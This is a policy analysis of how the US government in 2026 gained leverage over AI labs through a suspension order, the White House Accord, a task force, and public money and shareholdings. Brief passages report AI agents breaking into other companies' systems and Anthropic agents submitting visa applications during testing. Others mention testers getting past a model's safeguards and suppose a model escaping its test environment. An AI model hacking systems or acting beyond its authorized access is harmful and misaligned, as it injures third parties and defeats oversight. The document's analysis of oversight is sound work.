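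The severity scale is meant to give companies and officials a common way to judge jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic later published an early draft with five levels and invited comments. If other public models could match what Amazon got from Fable, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. An official might reasonably object that such a scale becomes more lenient as everyone's models get more dangerous.

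Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

### Which decisions changed hands

From June 12 to June 30, the government had the power to keep Fable 5 off the market. For the first two weeks, it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing either model, and for the last four days it chose which organizations could use Mythos 5. The government never held either model's weights, and the order did not stop Anthropic from training a successor.

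Anthropic regained the right to release its models under a standing threat of intervention, and Kessler told Congress that the bureau still had such tools. The result looks like Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, except that stepping in is easier than they assume, because writing a letter takes the Commerce Department little effort. Officials did have to worry, however, about foreign governments and investors losing confidence in American AI. Early access would also give the government better information about the next model before it decided whether to step in.

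The doubts about the order's legality gave Anthropic little bargaining power. The company had just filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Even a strong lawsuit could take months, and Anthropic would lose customers and worry investors every week the models stayed offline. Lutnick could get his commitments without having to defend the order in court.

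### A power to block releases, with rules

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if this testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and said that the order did not meet this standard.

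The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus replied that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. That is a fair explanation of why officials were alarmed, but someone who supports a government power with safeguards can still object to its use without them.

The better argument against Anthropic's position is that a statutory process may be too slow. If a jailbreak did give the public the full abilities of Mythos, attackers could do serious damage before a hearing ended. To address this, Congress could allow emergency orders that lapse after two weeks unless the department persuades a judge to extend them. Lutnick could still have acted on June 12, but he would have had to produce his evidence by June 26. Without such a law, the department can settle each case on whatever terms it likes. In August, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access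 Letter* (2026) criticized the administration's approach as "ad hoc and unpredictable". In September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick explained that he trusted Anthropic again because "They've done what we asked", which gives other labs little guidance on how to avoid a similar letter.

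## Voluntary commitments: the White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Ten days before Lutnick's letter took two Anthropic models offline, President Trump invited AI labs to let the government test their models before release. In the fall he added a one-page safety pledge, which six companies signed, and a task force to put it into practice. A lab can ignore all three without breaking the law, but it may hesitate because the government could send another letter like Lutnick's.

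### Testing by invitation

Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which houses the testing office CAISI, has only a consulting role.

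A lab can ask officials whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This may give officials some say in who gets access to a model first, but no power to stop its release.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this disclaimer covers only the section on model testing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and nothing in the order prohibited Lutnick's letter.

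Lawyers and the White House described the order differently. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House denied that it was overseeing models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but considers the NSA benchmarks and the review period significant new mechanisms. Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), warns that participation may become an industry norm. If it does, officials will notice which labs do not participate.

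### The Accord's four layers

On September 29, after a summer in which AI agents from several labs had broken into other companies' systems, Trump met more than a dozen technology leaders at the White House. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company agrees to four layers of control:

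1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
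4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that this could raise antitrust risks, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The one-page pledge doesn't give the companies a defense, though a formal voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could.

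The Biden administration brokered similar promises in 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The signatories of the 2026 Accord agreed only that it might at some point "make sense to codify these steps".

Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign the Accord, and neither did the heads of Palantir and the chipmaker AMD, who were also there, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon and Microsoft run much of the cloud computing that labs and their customers depend on, so the Accord leaves out companies that could help enforce it.

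Officials and the signatories met on December 3, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and the meeting produced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

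### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on October 4, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to the Hindustan Times, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

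Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That makes its report to Trump due around February 12, 2027. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is building a system through which labs would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The White House said the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

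The group's first case concerned Anthropic. During testing between May and August, the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a *New York Times* report that MeriTalk (2026) cites. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The task force is now considering whether to make incident reporting mandatory.

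### Who checks, and what follows a breach

The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The table compares the Accord with the June order and with the task force's demand for incident reports.

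| Commitment | Who checks it | Who sees the result | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access to models (June order) | Government testers; the NSA director decides which models count | Officials, who share assessments with labs "as appropriate" | No stated penalty |
| Internal controls (Accord) | The company's internal team, then its auditor | The board committee | The company fixes the problem |
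| Internal team (Accord) | The board committee | The board committee | No stated penalty |
| External auditor (Accord) | Nobody named | The board committee | No stated penalty |
| Board committee (Accord) | Nobody named | Not specified | No stated penalty |
| Incident reports (task force) | Officials, through Michael's planned system | The government | Officials "will not" tolerate delay, but have named no penalty |

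Under the Accord itself, every report goes no further than the company's own board. The directors could learn that a model keeps escaping its test environment, decide that a delay would cost too much, and tell nobody outside the company. Public companies also hire and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for that work and a regulator inspects the auditors.

Kupor has suggested filling part of this gap. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he describes a system in which auditors report to boards, and officials can verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The Accord includes no such system and leaves all six decision rights with the signatories.

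### How a voluntary promise can bind

A lab may comply with a request that no law backs if it fears what would happen otherwise. Suppose that complying costs the lab $c$, that it thinks refusal carries a probability $p$ of some sanction, and that the sanction would cost it $S$. If it cares only about the money, it complies when

$$c < pS .$$

Suppose officials ask a lab to delay a release by a month, which would cost it $200 million. If the only possible penalty for refusing is a $100 million fine, the lab refuses even if the fine is certain. But if the lab sees a 10 percent chance of an order that takes its best model offline for three weeks, at a cost of $3 billion, refusing costs $300 million on average, so it agrees to the delay. The government gets the delay without issuing an order that a judge could review.

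Leaving the sanctions undisclosed adds to the pressure. A lab could work out how far a published rule lets it go, but without one it has to guess both $p$ and $S$, and a cautious lab may give officials more than they would have asked for. Vague threats work only if labs believe them, and the June export-control order gave every lab a recent reason to do so.

In October, Michael gave them another reason to take such threats seriously. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that don't cooperate with the government. According to SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, a Korean account of the interview, the tools he mentioned ranged from limits on exporting technology that could help an adversary, through full export controls, to a ban on foreign nationals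 using the software. He cited the June order as an example. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

### Is it coercion?

Officials are "jawboning" when they use informal threats to get private parties to do what no law requires. The Cato Institute argues that Michael's remarks could fit this description. Companies negotiate a nominally voluntary agreement, but those that stay out face sanctions that the executive branch has not disclosed and can keep expanding. No published threshold defines when a company has broken the agreement, and no particular agency is responsible for deciding. Officials need not publish their reasons, so a company has little to contest in court. Cato is more worried about speech, because a president could use the same powers against a lab whose model he considers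 "too woke" or a source of misinformation, and call it a safety measure.

Coercion is a weaker explanation of why the companies signed, because Michael's interview appeared on October 19, nearly three weeks after the signing. Amazon and Microsoft declined to sign, and no public report suggests that the government punished them for it. The Accord also contains little that the labs opposed. Many already had internal safety teams, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been calling for government guardrails. Coercion more plausibly explains what has happened since, including the December deadlines, because by then the companies knew what Michael had in mind.

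Cato also overstates how helpless a company is. Anthropic won in one court against its supply-chain designation, and an American customer sued over the export-control order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten companies with regulatory action to suppress someone else's speech. But the ruling would help most against a demand to change a model's political output. A lab told to hand over a model for cyber testing would find it harder to argue that the demand was censorship, and it would still have to prove that officials had threatened it.

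Michael's two roles create a practical problem regardless of anyone's motives. He is building the system that will receive labs' reports of their own failures, and he has publicly threatened labs that displease the government. This gives labs the reason for secrecy that Aghion and Tirole describe, and a lab's lawyers may well decide that it need not report an ambiguous incident. Officials could reduce this risk by promising not to base sanctions on incidents that a lab reports promptly, as some regulators of other dangerous industries do.

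### Dialogue or statute

Clayton defends the administration's approach by arguing that the government needs to understand the technology before it restrains anyone. He wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps officials informed without holding developers back, and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The National Law Review similarly argues for independent audits, because detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete and the companies have knowledge that regulators may lack. Kupor adds that product-liability law already applies to AI developers and that an American slowdown would not stop other countries.

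Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes Michael's warning that Congress's "535 legislators" could produce a regulation that kills the industry. Michael said on November 4 that the task force would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to labs, which would at least partly answer Cato's complaint about undisclosed sanctions.

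The comparison with bank supervision works less well than Clayton suggests, because the task force has no statutory right to inspect a lab. Banks do talk candidly to the Federal Reserve, but they gain little by hiding a problem, since its examiners have a statutory right to inspect their books and would probably find it anyway.

Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for law. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported. Trump's own record supports Trahan's point about durability. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the next president could drop the task force just as easily.

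*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a September Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes a bill that senators from both parties have been negotiating. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test the developer's products. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would write many of the Accord's principles into law, according to Crowell & Moring. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules, so either bill would probably need a different president or a majority large enough to override a veto.

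A statute would last longer, but it would not by itself end informal pressure. Even if Congress created a careful procedure for blocking models, an official in a hurry could still bypass it by sending a letter under existing export-control law. Congress would have to change that law too.

### When companies help write the rules

A draft bill from Anthropic, summarized in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would do that. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce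 Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Anthropic's draft would answer most of Cato's objections, because it supplies a threshold, a responsible agency and a judge. It would also have made the June order against Anthropic much harder to impose. Congress needn't reject the draft for that reason, but it should check where Anthropic has set the threshold. A jailbreak that lets thousands of criminals carry out small frauds could do great harm without meeting the threshold.

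Companies influenced the June order too. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the version he signed (Fortune, 2026). That same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as a full framework offered while Washington was still searching for one.

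The industry may soon have a more formal role. Clayton may let its leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The labs know best which tests are informative, so standards written without them would probably be poor. But the labs could choose tests that their own models already pass, and officials without comparable expertise might not notice. The labs would then decide the safety standards in practice, though officials would have formal authority over them.

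### What the government's testers can do

Government testers can find flaws that labs miss. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and that an attack combining them succeeded about half the time. The government also has resources that labs cannot copy. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense.

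The testers' access is less assured because a lab decides whether to take part, which version of a model to provide, and how much of the 30 days to allow. Even a short test can reveal a weakness, as when Britain's AI Security Institute got past Fable's safeguards in hours, but 30 days of failed attempts would not show that a model is safe. Anthropic's promise of computing power for government testing eases a shortage of it but makes the testers depend more on a company they test.

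Staffing is probably also a constraint. The June order required the Office of Personnel Management to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which suggests that the government did not have enough. OpenAI complained that government reviews of its newest model were unsustainable, which could mean that officials asked for too much or that too few people were available to do the work quickly. The Senate proposal would let government auditors test a model without an invitation, but the Commerce Department would still have to recruit them from the small group of people the labs also want to hire.

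## Public money: data centers, federal land and government shareholdings

The government's testers need computing power from the labs, which often need the government's help to build more. The government can offer land, a faster grid connection, permits, loans, guaranteed purchases, help abroad or money for shares. In return it may get rent, interest, a share of the profits, computing time or a say in decisions. The government often gets one of these without the others. In November 2025, for example, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The loan earns interest but doesn't give officials a say in which models Microsoft runs on that electricity.

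### Stargate

Trump announced the Stargate project at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI. The first investors were those three companies and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, so the funding is not entirely private. The US government took no shares. Trump promised emergency declarations to help the project get electricity, and in July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, including those costing at least $500 million.

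At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, a venture led by the developer Crusoe owns the buildings. Oracle leases them, supplies the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI can switch machines from training a model to serving customers without government approval. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle could look for another customer. The government could claim the machines only through powers it has over any American data center, such as a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

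### Data centers on federal land

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It planned to lease the land to developers, who would pay to build, power and run the data centers. Each developer would own its data center and decide with its customers how to use the machines, unless the lease said otherwise.

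A lease of federal land can impose many conditions on an AI developer. President Biden's January 2025 order on federal sites would have made developers evaluate the national security implications of AI models developed there, but Trump revoked it that July. A future lease could reserve a tenth of the machines for the government or require notice before a large training run. How much a developer would accept depends mostly on its alternatives. Private land is easy to find, so the department can ask for more if its site comes with electricity that the developer would otherwise wait years to get.

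### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to link the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform. In December the department announced more than $320 million in research funding. It also announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The memorandums describe areas of cooperation and leave the binding terms to later contracts. Signing one doesn't by itself oblige a lab to hand over model weights or relax its usage restrictions.

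The department's computer deals contain firmer commitments. In October 2025 it and AMD announced two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, funded by about $1 billion of public and private money. The department hosts the machines at a laboratory that it owns and a contractor runs, the companies supply equipment and capital, and both sides share the computing time. The government has a right to part of each machine from the start, so it doesn't need a rated order to claim that part in an emergency. It would have to negotiate or use its legal powers if it needed the companies' part as well.

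### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus for AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is to use 1 gigawatt of that capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the country's national security adviser, builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The UAE also promised to fund data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it hosts.

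The US government provides diplomatic backing and export licenses for the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The UAE controls the land and the power supply, and could order G42 to take over the building if it later wanted to give machines meant for OpenAI's customers to its own intelligence service. Washington could not switch off the chips remotely, but it could block further shipments and tell OpenAI and Oracle to withdraw their staff and software. The first 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned campus, so a takeover at that stage would put the other 96 percent at risk. As more chips are installed, the threat to stop shipments will matter less, at least until the chips need replacing.

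| Arrangement | Money | Owner | Operator | Who can reassign the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate in Abilene | Companies and investors, including MGX | Crusoe's venture (buildings), Oracle (chips) | Oracle | OpenAI, while its contract lasts |
| Energy Department sites | The developer | US government (land), developer (data center) | The developer or its tenant | The developer and its customers, within the lease |
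| Lux and Discovery | Public and private | Government site, with equipment from the companies | The laboratory's contractor | Each side, within its share of computing time |
| Stargate UAE | G42 and its partners | G42 (site) | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle within US license terms, though the UAE could seize the site |

### The dispute over a federal backstop

OpenAI's spending plans soon raised the question of who would pay if they failed. In November 2025 the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop" (a promise to repay lenders if the borrower couldn't) could help finance OpenAI's chips. She withdrew the word within hours and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

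The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one frontier lab failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers. CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* repeats his statement that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories but had not sought any for data centers. This was accurate about guarantees, but in October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, which would also have moved part of the cost to taxpayers.

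A government loan guarantee would give officials bargaining power before they sign it. Suppose an AI lab wants to borrow $100 billion, and lenders ask for 9 percent interest without a guarantee or 5 percent with one. The guarantee would save the lab $4 billion a year, so officials could ask for a lot in return, perhaps a right to computing time or a veto over moving model weights abroad.

After signing, the government has a financial stake in the lab's survival. If the lab fails and its chips and buildings cover only 40 percent of the debt, taxpayers lose $60 billion. An official who then considers taking a dangerous model off the market, as Lutnick did in June 2026, also has to weigh the expected loss to taxpayers, which is $3 billion if the order raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. The lab doesn't need to raise this in negotiations, because the Treasury can calculate it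 too.

Officials can protect themselves by writing continuing powers over the borrower into a loan guarantee. Congress did so in 1979, when it guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler. A federal board reviewed Chrysler's operating and financing plans, and the government received warrants, rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Chrysler repaid the loans early. A lab that refused such supervision would have to borrow at the higher rate lenders charge without a guarantee. The supervision may be one reason Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred not to have one.

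### Intel

In August 2025, about two weeks after Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, the chipmaker agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the government had already agreed to pay Intel this money. About $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military, and Intel still has to earn it. The shares for that portion stay in escrow until the government pays.

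The holding is passive. Intel said that it brings no board seat and no governance or information rights. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board opposes. It may vote freely only if the proposal would:

- break the share agreement or the warrants;
- unwind or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government; or
- seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

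Suppose some Intel shareholders propose a change of strategy that the board opposes, and all shareholders vote. The government votes its 9.9 percent with the board, so the proposal needs 50 of the remaining 90.1 percentage points, or about 55.5 percent of the other shares. The government's stake therefore makes Intel's management more secure, which is an example of Hart and Moore's separation of profit from control.

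The government also gave up some control, because the new agreement releases Intel from most of the obligations attached to its grants. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, summarizing an investigation by *Fortune*, reports that the deal also removed terms that could have made Intel return $2.2 billion in earlier grants. A government can insist on results while it can still withhold or reclaim a grant, but once it has paid for shares, its main choice is whether to keep them.

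The warrants put more pressure on Intel than any other part of the deal. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the existing stake at roughly $41 billion in late October 2026, which implies a share price of about $95. At that price, the government would gain about $18 billion by exercising the warrants, mostly at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell the business, but the warrants discourage it from doing so before they expire in August 2030.

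Intel also warned investors that the Commerce Department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with later changes in federal law. This gives the government a little residual control that its shares do not. Intel described enforcing a contract against the government as inherently uncertain, so it would have difficulty contesting such a change.

### US Steel and Elmet

A government can get far more control for much less money. When Trump approved the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in June 2025, the government received one "golden share" that pays nothing and that it cannot sell. Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025) lists its powers from a post by Lutnick. Without the consent of the president or his designee, US Steel may not:

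- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the country;
- change its name;
- reduce, waive or delay $14 billion of near-term investment;
- move production or jobs abroad; or
- close or idle plants before certain dates, apart from normal temporary stoppages.

Further terms cover salaries, raw materials and acquisitions. The government can also appoint a director. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the seat to a Commerce Department lawyer and named an under secretary to exercise the vetoes. PublicSource found in securities filings that Trump controls these powers while he is president, but that the Treasury and Commerce departments will control them under any other president.

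The government soon used its influence over US Steel, which planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. According to Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, the administration made the company keep processing steel there. A government that can veto a plant's closure can thus use that power to keep the plant running. Similarly, a veto over withdrawing AI models could force a lab to keep serving a model it had come to consider unsafe.

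The US Steel list would otherwise be of little use for controlling an AI lab, because it says nothing about who may buy the steel or what for. A golden share in a lab would need vetoes over training, weights or permitted uses. It would also stop at the company's edge. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* points out that the share covers US Steel but not Nippon Steel's foreign operations, and a golden share in OpenAI would similarly not cover G42's buildings in Abu Dhabi. (China holds small stakes with special rights in some of its internet companies.)

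In September 2026, the Pentagon committed $450 million to Elmet, a company that makes tungsten parts for missiles, and received preferred shares and warrants, with its voting power initially capped at 19.9 percent. The Pentagon can appoint a director, and Elmet needs its consent for certain financing, dividends and changes of control. The Pentagon can also reserve the entire output of the projects it funds for national defense, even if no one has declared an emergency. A similar clause for a data center would let the Pentagon claim every machine it had paid for, even during a training run or after the lab had signed up other customers.

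### How many stakes, and what they are worth

By early December 2026, counts of the Trump administration's equity stakes usually gave 41 companies or 49 deals. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its figure from the Cato Institute, but "owns" is too strong because many of the deals had not closed. Cato's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that 15 of the 41 deals had closed, four had closed in part and 22 had only been announced.

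Cato counts each company once. It leaves out stakes in a company's individual projects and everything the Development Finance Corporation bought under authority Congress gave it in 2018. Observer includes that agency's deals and reports a larger total of 49 deals worth $30.8 billion. Different methods also produced different counts in September, when the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, counted 39 deals worth $27.7 billion and Cato counted 30, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026).

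Agencies have committed the $30.8 billion, but not all of it is for shares. WTOP News' *Uncle Sam Is Buying Stocks. Should Investors Follow?* (2026) reported in June that half the deals then on the council's list involved debt. The holdings are probably worth well over what the government committed, since the Intel stake alone had risen as high as $61 billion before falling to $41 billion. Their total market value is harder to establish. Dagens' *Billions gone missing?* reports that no central database lists all the holdings, and a third of the Intel shares were still in escrow.

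The legal basis for government shareholdings is also uncertain, because only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to hold equity. A Senate defense bill would give the Pentagon explicit authority through 2037, but only for suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, so it would not cover AI labs.

### What came of the plans for AI labs

In June 2026 the news site NOTUS reported that officials were discussing government stakes in leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump confirmed the idea the next day and spoke of making the American public a partner in the companies. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to households. Altman had first proposed something similar to Trump in 2025.

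The administration could not settle on a structure. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta showed little interest. In July, Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) described reports that OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent stake, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. When *TIME* asked Trump in the fall about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No public report showed a completed deal by December 1, 2026.

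Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in a June 18 bill that would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue give half their stock to a public fund. The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The fund would hold voting shares and get equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Those terms would let public appointees block a training run if they voted together, while the donated 5 percent in OpenAI's plan would mainly bring in money.

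Even ordinary voting shares may give little control over a lab. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Anthropic gives a trust the power to choose a majority of its board. To control either company, a government that bought a large stake would still have to negotiate a change to these rules or use its other powers.

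A stake could also make the government a less impartial regulator. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the fall, 5 percent would be worth $70 billion, and an order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public $7 billion on paper. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned part of one supplier and a competitor offered a better price, the Cato Institute reports. Had the government owned part of OpenAI in February 2026, Anthropic could have argued that officials stood to profit from replacing it.

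The opposite view is that a stake would help a government regulate. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* recounts that Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told Semafor that the holdings in the AI supply chain could become "an important point of leverage" for a later president. Shares with consent rights could give that president leverage, but a stake like the one in Intel would give very little, except perhaps through the threat of selling it.

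### Does money buy control?

Public money is small compared with what the industry spends. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made roughly $400 billion in capital investments in 2025. The $30.8 billion the government committed over nearly two years, mostly to chipmakers and mineral companies, is less than 8 percent of that. The Genesis Mission's $320 million equals about seven hours of the four companies' capital spending at the 2025 rate.

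The government's influence over a company depends less on what share of the cost it pays than on whether the company can get the same thing elsewhere. A lab that loses a $300 million federal grant can usually raise the money from investors. If it loses a grid connection or an export license, no amount of money may be enough to replace it. This is why the US government has more say over Stargate UAE's future chips than over Intel's customers, even though it owns shares in Intel and put no equity into Stargate UAE.

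The US government has used export licenses to seek a share of revenue from AI chip sales to China and to restrict those sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold there in exchange for licenses. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent. (Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* puts the eventual share at an estimated 15 to 20 percent.) A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 added independent testing, security checks on buyers and a cap on sales to China relative to sales in the United States. Critics doubt that the payments are legal, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and Congress has barred fees for license applications.

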